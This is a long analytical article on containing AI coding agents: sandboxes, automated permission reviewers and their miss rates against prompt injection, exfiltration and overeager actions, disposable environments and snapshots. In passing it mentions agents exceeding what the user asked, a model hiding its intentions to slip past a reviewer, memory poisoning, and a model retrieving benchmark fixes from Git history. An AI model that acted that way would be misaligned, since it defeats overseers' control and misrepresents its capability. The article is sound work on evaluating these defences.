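The most direct evidence on whether people catch dangerous commands comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

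The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The overlap is also informative:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person checking everything that auto mode allowed would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

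Developers may well do better than this on their own machines, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. The decline could also partly reflect who the testers were, since people who click fast get through more prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells auto mode. But 13.6% is so low that real developers could be several times as careful and still do much worse than auto mode.

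Yan's experiment makes human review look better. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, and participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. But the conditions were close to the best case for human review, because the prompts described each action in plain language, a session had only 18 of them, and a large share deserved a refusal. A developer who sees a hundred shell commands a day, nearly all of them fine, has a harder job.

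A sandbox leaves fewer prompts to read, but the evidence that this improves attention is mixed. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% gives the idea some support, though even their early rate was poor. In Yan's study, the group with 10 prompts blocked 54% of the excessive actions, no better than the group with 18. Salerno and colleagues also found that some developers relax inside a sandbox, with 82.2% saying they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. This is sensible for actions the sandbox contains, but less so for a request to leave it.

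The prompts that a sandbox removes probably provided little protection, and most were for actions whose damage the sandbox limits anyway. The main exception is damage to the project itself. A command that deletes uncommitted work in the project folder now runs without giving the user a chance to refuse, although users often wasted that chance.

Some developers keep watching an agent after they stop approving its actions. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

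### Reviewers with and without a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that doesn't need a sandbox and sorts actions into three tiers. File reads, searches and anything the user's narrower rules allow run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, since version control makes them easy to review later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that either allows or blocks the action. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

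When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and usually tries another approach. The reviewer in Yan's study instead passed doubtful actions to a person. It flagged all seven excessive actions, but participants then approved 46% of them.

Auto mode can replace the sandbox as a way to avoid prompts, and Anthropic promotes it partly for that reason. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Auto mode works immediately with its default rules, so its C in the break-even formula is smaller, while its G is about the same.

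OpenAI and Cursor use their reviewers for actions the sandbox can't contain. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the user's allowlist skip both the sandbox and the reviewer. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project before it decides, because the safety of a command that runs a script can depend on the script.

The sandbox reduces the number of decisions the reviewer has to make, from 10,000 to 720 in OpenAI's snapshot, and limits the damage if the reviewer gets one wrong. The reviewer handles requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, which would otherwise make the sandbox annoying enough to turn off.

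*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a research system that combines sandboxing and review more closely. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's build file, so Caper runs each command in a sandbox first and shows the reviewer what happened. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the changes. On 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On a second benchmark, Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless commands. The sandbox makes the reviewer more accurate, a benefit that a count of prompts would not measure.

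### Error rates and added cost

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. It can block something harmless, which wastes time, or allow something harmful. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Each one usually costs the agent a retry and the developer nothing. Misses vary a lot from test to test:

| Test | Reviewer | Harmful actions missed |
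|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | Claude Code auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Claude Code auto mode | 5.7% |
| Commands from the tester study | Claude Code auto mode | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | Claude Code auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic overeager behaviour | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injection | Codex Auto-review | 0.7% |

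The first row is the most realistic but the least precise, because with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for someone who was running with no prompts, but arguably worse for someone who approves every action carefully. The tester study suggests that the second group is small. The Apollo figure comes from attacks designed to find failures, so it doesn't describe ordinary use.

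The two reviewers' rates aren't comparable, since each company built its own tests. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare them on prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so the models themselves were responsible for nearly all of Claude's result. The reviewer's effect may be easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. But Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox on, so the drop to 5.83% could be due to the reviewer or the sandbox.

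Wu and colleagues, who don't sell a coding agent, tested six existing systems, including auto mode. Their range of 14.8% to 21.2% is less flattering than most of the companies' own results. However, they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result may not match the product that customers use, and they were comparing it with a system of their own.

OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. A model that was hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

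Each review also adds expense and delay because it requires an extra call to a model. Anthropic keeps the cost down by limiting the first stage to a single word of output, and by using almost the same input in both stages so that the second can reuse the first's processing. Cursor found that the models that reason least weren't always the fastest, because a model that struggled with the policy could take longer to reach a worse answer. Neither company reports how long the reviews take. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier, though the reviews still use computing power.

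### Do auto mode users get more done?

Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review and merge. This is the only figure from the three companies that measures output rather than how often agents stop. The increase would be a large productivity gain if auto mode caused it.

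Anthropic doesn't describe randomly assigning developers to auto mode or comparing the same people before and after they started using it. Developers who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's earlier data, from when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run fully unprompted in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

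To see how much self-selection could matter, suppose that 20 of 100 new users and 40 of 100 experienced users adopt auto mode, and that it has no effect on anyone's output. If experienced users ship twice as many pull requests as new ones, adopters will still average 17% more than everyone else. If they ship three times as many, the gap is 26%. A threefold difference between heavy and light users seems entirely possible, so self-selection could explain all of the 25% or only part of it. Fewer interruptions surely help some people, and Anthropic names companies such as Nuro that run agents overnight, which is hard to do with manual permission prompts.

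More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, either. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, in which developers who adopted command-line coding agents merged more pull requests, and the increase lasted. They also cite research by Gao and colleagues showing that pull requests written partly by AI receive fewer comments and reviews. Some of the increase might come from people checking the code less.

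Anthropic could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Auto mode became the default on some plans in mid-August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If auto mode raises output, pull requests should have risen on the plans that changed their default but not on the others over the same weeks. Self-selection would matter much less in this comparison, because most people on those plans who switched to auto mode did so because the default changed.

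Even a clean 25% would be a return on replacing manual prompts with a reviewer. It says nothing about sandboxes.

### What the sandbox still saves once a reviewer is on

Reviewers are becoming the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283, and Cursor now starts new users with both a reviewer and a sandbox. More and more developers are therefore choosing between a reviewer alone and a reviewer with a sandbox, without considering manual prompts.

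In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer passed 3 of 720 requests to a person. If there would have been 4,500 prompts without a sandbox, and the reviewer had passed on the same share of them, about 19 would have reached a person. By this rough estimate, adding the sandbox cuts interruptions from 19 to 3 over four weeks, a saving of about 16.

| Already in use | Stops in 10,000 actions | Stops after adding a sandbox | Saved per week at 8 seconds each |
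|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | 4,500 | 720 | 2.1 hours |
| Automated reviewer | 19 | 3 | about half a minute |

Even if each stop took a minute, the stops in the second row would total only 4 minutes a week. The estimate probably overstates the sandbox's benefit, because actions inside the sandbox are milder than those that cross its boundary, so a reviewer would stop fewer of them.

A sandbox can still speed up the agent a little by removing some reviews. If each review took 2 seconds, which is a guess, skipping 3,780 of them would save the agent about half an hour each week. The developer benefits only when they are waiting for the agent.

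Commands that fail inside the sandbox reduce the time saved. In a forum post titled *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, one Cursor user asked for a way to keep the allowlists but skip the sandbox, because so many things failed there and wasted time. That is a single complaint, but a few failures a week would cancel a saving of half a minute.

Once a reviewer is the default, the sandbox loses most of the productivity return it gets from reducing prompts. The remaining benefit is mostly A, the loss the sandbox prevents when the reviewer allows something harmful, which could be substantial with miss rates around 10%. A developer who thinks only about time would have little reason to set up a sandbox to reduce prompts, but might keep one that came already set up, as it does in Codex and Cursor, if it rarely got in the way.

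## Disposable environments, repeatable results and parallel work

A disposable environment can save time even when there are few prompts left to remove, because it starts from a known state, without old files or mismatched versions that cause faults. Several agents can also work at once, each in its own sandbox, without interfering with each other.

### From image to deletion

A disposable environment starts from an image, a saved file system that contains an operating system, language tools, libraries and usually a copy of the project. If an agent fixed the failing date test in such an environment, the work might go like this:

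1. Before anyone makes a request, a scheduled job builds the image from a written recipe that lists the tools and their versions.
2. The developer sends the request. The service starts a container or virtual machine from the image and fetches the newest commits.
3. The agent installs the missing date library, edits the function and runs the tests.
4. The agent commits the edit to a new branch and pushes it to the company's code host, perhaps with logs or screenshots as evidence.
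5. The service deletes the environment, including the library, the test data and any program still running.

Deleting the library is useful. If the agent forgot to add it to the project's list of dependencies, the tests will fail in the next fresh environment and somebody will fix the list. On a laptop the library stays installed, so the mistake might go unnoticed until a colleague tries to run the code.

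### Starting from a known state

Human engineers had this problem long before agents. GitHub (2021) describes how harmless-looking changes could break an engineer's local setup and take hours to repair. This happened so often that the setup script had a `--nuke-from-orbit` option, which deleted as much as it responsibly could to restore a working state. Switching to a branch with new dependencies could require 45 minutes of setup. GitHub moved most of this work to Codespaces, its cloud workspaces, where engineers use roughly one workspace per branch and open a new one if it breaks.

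GitHub's *Prebuilding codespaces is generally available* (2022) describes the experience of one customer, Vanta, where environments that engineers had set up by hand diverged within weeks, often making testing difficult. Prebuilt workspaces cut the time needed to get a new hire a working environment from two days to a minute.

GitHub sells Codespaces, and neither account measures how many hours a week engineers were losing. The two accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how large it usually is.

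### Two agents, one port and one database

Suppose one agent is fixing the date function while another renames a database column. Each agent tests its work by starting the web server on port 8000 and connecting to the project's database on the developer's laptop. Git worktrees give each agent its own source folder, so the agents don't overwrite each other's edits.

The date agent starts its server first, and the second agent's server fails because port 8000 is taken. The second agent might then stop the date agent's server, or run its tests against that server and unknowingly test the wrong code. Once the second agent renames the column, the date agent's tests also start to fail, and the date agent may waste time trying to fix a date function that already works.

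*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) says that Git worktrees isolate code but not the running program, and that teams quickly discover the difference. Teams can separate the running programs by hand. Kolibri's *Multi-Agent / Multi-Worktree Setup* tells contributors to the open-source learning platform to give each agent its own data folder and separate ports for two servers. A new worktree also lacks files that Git ignores, and Atomic Object, a software consultancy, found that missing build outputs could stop the app from compiling. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a "don't ask again" approval given in one worktree usually applies in all of them.

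If two agents each have their own container and database, both can use port 8000, and if one renames a column, the other's database doesn't change. They can still interfere with each other through anything they share outside the containers, such as a test account with a payment provider. If both edit the same function, the conflict appears when someone merges the branches. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 people who ran agents in parallel, and 11 of them divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs.

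*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) measured part of the benefit of separating agents. A manager agent divided each task among several engineer agents. The engineers either shared a folder and were told not to interfere with each other, or each had their own worktree.

| Benchmark | One agent | Several, shared folder | Several, own worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
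| Commit0-Lite (writing software libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

On PaperBench, which doesn't give the agents a file structure to divide up, several agents in one folder did worse than a single agent. The 3-point gain from worktrees on Commit0-Lite could be partly luck, but the gain of almost 8 points on PaperBench is less likely to be explained by luck. The experiment compared only shared folders and worktrees, so it didn't measure what separate ports and databases would add.

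Containers would sometimes add little to what worktrees already provide for parallel work. *Glite ARF* (2026), a framework for research with coding agents, ran twelve sessions in worktrees on a single Mac with 48 GB of memory. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark about updating tests, used worktrees because they were much lighter than a container per project and kept its tasks separate enough. A developer who wants only parallel work may therefore stop at worktrees, which don't contain an agent and so add no safety. Containers help more in projects that run servers and databases.

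### Machines built for people and later given to agents

Some large companies had isolated development machines before coding agents existed. Stripe's *Minions* describes the payment company's devboxes, which are cloud machines preloaded with its code and services. Many engineers use one per task and may have half a dozen running at once. Stripe later put its unattended coding agents, called minions, on the same machines. Devboxes can't reach real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses, so Stripe lets minions work without permission prompts.

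In March 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that minions were producing over 1,300 pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in earlier trials. Minions still account for a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports over 57,000 pull requests created with AI coding assistance in March. At 1,300 a week, minions would have produced about 5,800 that month, or about a tenth as many.

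Similarly, Uber's *Devpod* (2022) reports that over 60% of the company's software engineers had adopted its remote environments by November 2022. Typical builds ran 1.8 times as fast as on laptops, and long builds ran 2.5 times as fast. Most of the speedup probably came from bigger machines, with up to 48 processor cores, and from preloaded files, rather than from isolation.

*Agentic SDLC at Uber* (Medisetty and Huda, 2026) reports that Uber has since adapted Devpods for agents, which can start work within seconds. It also reports that agents are involved in more than 70% of Uber's pull requests, but this figure includes agents on laptops. A better measure of agents' work in Devpods comes from *Inside Uber's agent-ready platform behind 11% of merged PRs* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which attributes 11% of merged pull requests to Uber's background agents, also called Minion, which run in Devpods.

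Companies that built environments for agents report that agents write a higher share of merged pull requests. At the finance company Ramp, every agent session gets its own databases and supporting services, so agents can't conflict over them. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026) puts the agent's share at about 50%, and Linear's later customer story, *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*, puts it at 75%. At Cursor, agents in their own virtual machines wrote about 10% of merged pull requests in December 2025. Ma's *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* reports that the share had passed 40% by May 2026, and it had passed 50% by July.

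It's hard to know how much of this to credit to isolation, because models improved a lot over the same months and Cursor and Modal sell these environments. Hogan and Saripalli report in *How we set up our cloud agent environment* that Cursor's agents were still bad at running the company's code after the virtual machines worked. They became reliable once Cursor built a simple command-line tool that starts all its services. Isolation lets an agent work unattended, but the agent also needs a way to run and test the program.

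Stripe, GitHub and Uber had already paid for most of this to help their engineers, so containing agents cost them relatively little extra. Stripe also did it partly for safety, so that its engineers could experiment without doing damage. Other companies held back. Landgraf, writing for Ona, which sells cloud development environments, concedes that the case for them was real but "never urgent enough to force a move" before agents arrived. This suggests that for many companies the return from human engineers alone didn't cover the cost, or didn't clearly enough for anyone to act.

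### Why benchmarks and training use fresh containers

A coding benchmark gives an agent a task and then checks the state of the environment, often by running tests. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that reports booking a flight succeeds only if the reservation is in the database. If an earlier attempt left a reservation there, the next agent could pass without doing anything. Benchmarks also run many attempts at once, and these could collide like the two agents on the laptop. A fresh container for each attempt prevents both problems.

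Changes left over from earlier attempts do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If the second attempt starts with the first attempt's fix already in place, training rewards whatever the model did in that second attempt.

A fresh container doesn't help if the image includes the answer. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, Cursor found that 63% of one Claude model's successes came from retrieving the fix rather than working it out. After Cursor blocked access to the project's Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

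Images can also stop working. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, used images with fixed contents so that results would be repeatable. Nine of its 89 tasks still depended on something online that later changed, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), which is one reason to run builds offline. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing two models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation.

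### How a memory limit can change a score

Two containers can start from the same image and still give different results if one has more memory. Container software reserves a set amount of memory for each container and kills the container if it goes over a limit. Anthropic's test system had set the reserved amount and the limit to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt.

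Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports what happened when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource settings, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. These are the results for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the strict limit | 2.1% | No clear difference |
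| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Tripling the resource limit prevented many crashes but didn't clearly improve the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the success rate by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were also helping agents solve problems. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory before they wrote any of the solution. A model that wrote the mathematics itself could succeed with less memory.

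The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting the resource limit above the reserved amount and being sceptical of benchmark leads under 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose its resource settings, and now treats any change to the agent's environment as a reason to rerun the trials.

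The same problem could mislead a team that compares an agent with and without a sandbox. If the laptop has 32 GB of memory and the container has 4 GB, the agent may do worse in the container because it has less memory, not because it is isolated. The team should give both setups the same resources before deciding that containment makes the agent less useful.

### The same environment, but different code

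A repeatable environment doesn't make the model's output repeatable. Models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so two attempts from the same image can produce different edits. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempts they counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, was zero.

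Suppose two agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so one could easily lead by 2 points by chance. Averaging ten runs of the whole benchmark for each agent would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

In everyday development, the check on an agent's work is repeatable, even though the agent may not write the same fix twice. Anyone can start the same image, load the agent's branch and rerun the tests, and they should usually get the same result.

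### What disposable environments cost

The first drawback is start-up time. GitHub's early cloud workspaces took over 45 minutes to create, including 20 minutes to copy a repository of almost 13 GB. GitHub cut the total to five minutes by copying only recent history at first and building an image every night. Keeping a pool of finished workspaces ready cut it to ten seconds.

Start-up time largely determines whether it's worth creating a new environment for every task. Suppose a broken environment takes three hours to repair, and a fresh one always avoids the fault. If the developer has to wait for the start, a new environment pays off only when the chance of such a fault is higher than:

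| Start-up time | Break-even chance of a fault per task |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 2.8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.09% |

A setup that causes a fault in one task out of four would be terrible, but a rate of one in a thousand is plausible. Waiting for the environment to start matters less if the developer is doing something else. Small projects may not need much work to reach a workable setup. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* (2026) gives a time of 30 seconds for starting a sandbox, copying a popular JavaScript library and installing what it needs.

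Keeping machines ready means paying for some that nobody is using. Agents also leave a machine idle while they wait for the model to respond, though Cloudflare charges for processor time only when a sandbox is using the processor.

Someone also has to keep the image up to date. Ramp rebuilds each repository's image every 30 minutes. Cursor's automated agent, Cloud Doctor, looks for failures in its environments and proposes repairs. Ma writes that when an environment lacks something the agent needs, the only sign is often slightly worse work, which people may blame on the model. A team could use a bad image for weeks and conclude that agents aren't much use on its code.

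Deleting an environment can also delete its caches, the saved results that let build tools skip work they have already done. Companies can put caches in the image, as Stripe does, or keep them on another server. This can be harder with ready-made products. Dropbox's *Introducing Nova, our internal platform for coding agents* explains that the company's large codebase depends on a build system with caching and remote execution, and that off-the-shelf agent tools weren't designed for the company's requirements. Rebuilding the image can be faster if most of it hasn't changed. Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford report in *Development environments for your cloud agents* that Cursor's image builds run 70% faster when they can reuse saved parts.

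### When to keep an environment

A long-lived environment is better when it is slow to rebuild or contains work that someone will need again. Uber made its Devpods persistent so that engineers wouldn't lose their personal setup, files and code changes. To limit the cost, it deletes the containers of inactive Devpods and moves their disks to cheaper storage. In 2022 a new Devpod took two to three minutes to create. Uber planned to use short-lived ones for jobs such as code review once it could create them in under three seconds.

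Long tasks are another reason. Husain (2026) points out in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* that an agent may work for hours or days, so the short-lived machines that companies use for automated tests are a poor fit. An agent may also need to remember things between tasks. LiteLLM, which makes software for working with AI models, first gave its agent a fresh sandbox for every session, but wanted an agent that persisted between sessions.

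A team can often keep an agent's notes and unfinished branch without keeping the whole machine, by storing them elsewhere and loading them into a new environment the next day. This doesn't remove every risk of persistence. Anthropic warns that if an attacker gets an instruction into an agent's saved memory or workspace, the agent will load it again each time it starts.

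## Snapshots and rollback

A disposable environment can only return to its starting image. If an agent works for an hour and then runs a bad command, starting fresh loses that hour's work. With a snapshot taken partway through, the developer can go back to a point before the mistake.

People use snapshots to undo damage, to resume work after a crash, and to try several continuations from the same point. In the break-even formula, undoing damage counts mostly towards A, the loss avoided, while the other two uses count towards G, the productivity return.

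### What a snapshot saves

Suppose the agent fixing the date function has edited two files, installed the date library, filled a test database and started the web server. The kind of snapshot determines what a rollback restores.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the list of pending steps but no files. Cline, a coding agent inside a code editor, copies the project folder into a hidden Git repository after each edit or command. E2B, which sells cloud sandboxes, briefly pauses a sandbox to save its files, memory and running programs. Docker can also save a container's file system as a new image, but not the programs running in it.

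| What the snapshot saves | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and progress | LangGraph | Edits, library, database and server |
| Project files | Cline | Library and database if they are outside the project, and the server |
| Container's file system | Docker commit | The running server and anything held only in memory |
| Files, memory and processes | E2B | Anything outside the sandbox |

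Restoring only part of the state can create new problems. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps that record, the agent may release the infected version as verified.

Wu and colleagues restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five systems. In 67% of the runs, the restore left out something that could change the task's outcome. This never happened with E2B. In 489 of 694 runs with Cline and Hermes, a general-purpose agent that also saves project files, related parts of the saved state ended up mismatched.

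### How long snapshots take

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compare common methods with their own in *DeltaBox*. The figures for E2B and DeltaBox are averages they measured on the same kind of workload, and the others are typical ranges.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Running processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Not saved |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Not saved |
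| Firecracker virtual machine | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Saved, but the disk needs a separate snapshot |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Saved |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Saved |

Most of the slower methods copy far more than they need to. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox saves only the changes:

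1. The agent finishes a command and waits for the model's next reply.
2. DeltaBox makes the current layer of file changes read-only and adds an empty layer on top, which collects all later edits.
3. It splits off a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The two share memory until one of them changes something, so making the duplicate is quick. DeltaBox also writes a copy to disk in the background.
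4. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate.

Saving a snapshot takes 10.83 milliseconds, but the agent loses no time because it is waiting for the model anyway. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has discarded the duplicate and must use the copy on disk.

Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches in which an agent repeatedly returned to an earlier state and tried something else. Snapshots and restores added 1–2% to the running time with DeltaBox and 64–86% with E2B. An average search had about 26 snapshots and 28 restores, which would take E2B roughly 40 seconds. One developer might not mind that delay, but it matters more in reinforcement learning, where expensive processors wait while the system prepares the sandboxes. Dong and colleagues estimate that the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time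 with DeltaBox and 66–67% with E2B.

Some of DeltaBox's speed comes from weaker separation. It runs several branches of a search inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, while E2B typically gives each branch its own machine. DeltaBox also doesn't save files outside the project folder it manages, so a rollback could miss a library installed elsewhere.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves only the changes. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 software-building tasks, it added under 3%, compared with 59% for full copies.

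### Rolling back automatically

A snapshot is useful only if someone restores it. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that makes this decision itself. It treats a command like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace. The prototype runs harmless commands such as `git status` directly and refuses obviously destructive ones. For anything in between, such as installing a package, it does the following:

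1. It copies the project folder.
2. It runs the command.
3. If the command reports an error, it restores the copy. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

In tests, the prototype restored the folder after all 20 failed commands and blocked all 20 destructive ones. Copying a 250 MB folder lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. The extra 1.82 seconds is an overhead of 39%, though Yan gives it as 14.5%.

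The larger problem is that step 3 deletes the copy when a command reports success. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so the prototype would delete the only remaining copy of that folder. The perfect score therefore covers only commands that fail visibly, which are often the easiest mistakes to notice. Keeping each copy until the developer has reviewed the work would help, but it would use more disk space.

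### When undoing damage covers its cost

Whether regular snapshots are worth taking depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, as in the earlier estimate for permission prompts. In one set of runs that Dong and colleagues examined, 77% of steps only read or searched files. If that share holds here, the remaining 23%, or 575 actions in a five-day week, might need a snapshot first.

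Suppose also that a bad command takes two hours to repair by hand but five minutes with a snapshot, a saving of 115 minutes. Copying the project folder 575 times a week, at 1.82 seconds each, takes about 17.4 minutes. The copies therefore save time overall if the agent makes such a mistake more often than about once every 6.6 weeks, or about once in 3,800 commands.

If the agent damaged only committed source code, the developer could probably restore it with Git in 10 minutes, so a snapshot would save only 5 minutes.

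| Snapshot method | Time per week | Break-even if repair takes 2 hours | Break-even if repair takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a 250 MB folder | 17 minutes | One mistake every 6.6 weeks | 3.5 mistakes a week |
| E2B | 10 minutes | One every 11 weeks | 2 a week |
| DeltaBox | 6 seconds | One every 21 years | One every 48 weeks |

DeltaBox snapshots are worth taking even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The value of the slower methods depends on whether the agent can damage things that Git doesn't cover, such as uncommitted work or a test database.

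The table probably overstates how much developer time snapshots take, because it counts every second the agent waits as a second of the developer's time. But it also leaves out some drawbacks. Rolling back discards any good work done since the snapshot, and a developer may not notice the damage until the right snapshot is gone. Hermes, for example, keeps at most 20 snapshots per project by default.

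### Resuming after a crash

A crash can interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a snapshot saves when this happens. They stopped a Codex agent at a chosen step, then let it recover once from a new snapshot and once from whatever it would have had without that snapshot. They did this on 12 programming tasks and based their main results on the 10 that the agent finished successfully.

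The first snapshot saved 100 seconds per crash, after subtracting the 4.41 seconds it took to create. A second snapshot, taken one step later, lost 1.1 seconds, which could easily be chance. It preserved another 42 seconds of work, but recovery took about 100 seconds from either snapshot. A resumed agent works out the remaining steps again instead of replaying them, so preserving more work doesn't necessarily save more time.

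By these figures, the first snapshot is worth taking if the chance of a crash is above about 4% (4.41 ÷ 104.41). The chance is probably lower than that for a short task on a reliable laptop, but it could easily be higher for a long task on a cloud machine that may shut down without warning.

Akewar and Ranjan's tasks had only three or four steps, with 74% of the work in the first, so one snapshot captured nearly everything worth saving. A build with several slow stages might justify more snapshots. Undoing damage also requires more frequent snapshots than resuming work does, because the developer wants one from just before the bad command.

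### Searching over alternatives

Using snapshots for search could bring the largest productivity return, since an agent that can go back and try again might solve problems it would otherwise fail. Graviet and Shah (2026) tested this in *Returning to Development States*. Graviet works at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and Shah is at the University of Waterloo. They expected branching from snapshots to beat starting over, but it did much worse.

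They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark. Each method had five tries at each task, with a budget of one million tokens per try. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.)

- With fresh retries, the budget paid for three attempts, each starting from the original environment.
- With branching, one root attempt ran first while the system saved full snapshots. The system ranked these using signals such as file edits and test activity. It then restored promising ones for up to two child attempts, each by a new agent with no memory of the root's conversation.

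| Task | Solved with fresh retries | Solved with branching |
|---|---|---|
| git-multibranch | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| extract-elf | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| custom-memory-heap-crash | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| code-from-image | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| large-scale-text-editing | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Graviet and Shah identify four causes:

- The root and its children shared one budget. A weak root left poor snapshots for every child, and children often ran out of tokens before finishing a repair. A weak retry doesn't affect the next one.
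- Snapshots preserved mistakes too. A child that inherited a plausible but wrong solution tended to keep editing it instead of reconsidering.
- A new agent inherited the machine but not the old agent's understanding of it. One child used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh retry needed about 90,000 over 11.
- The system was bad at choosing snapshots. Early versions sometimes treated installing a package, or an agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

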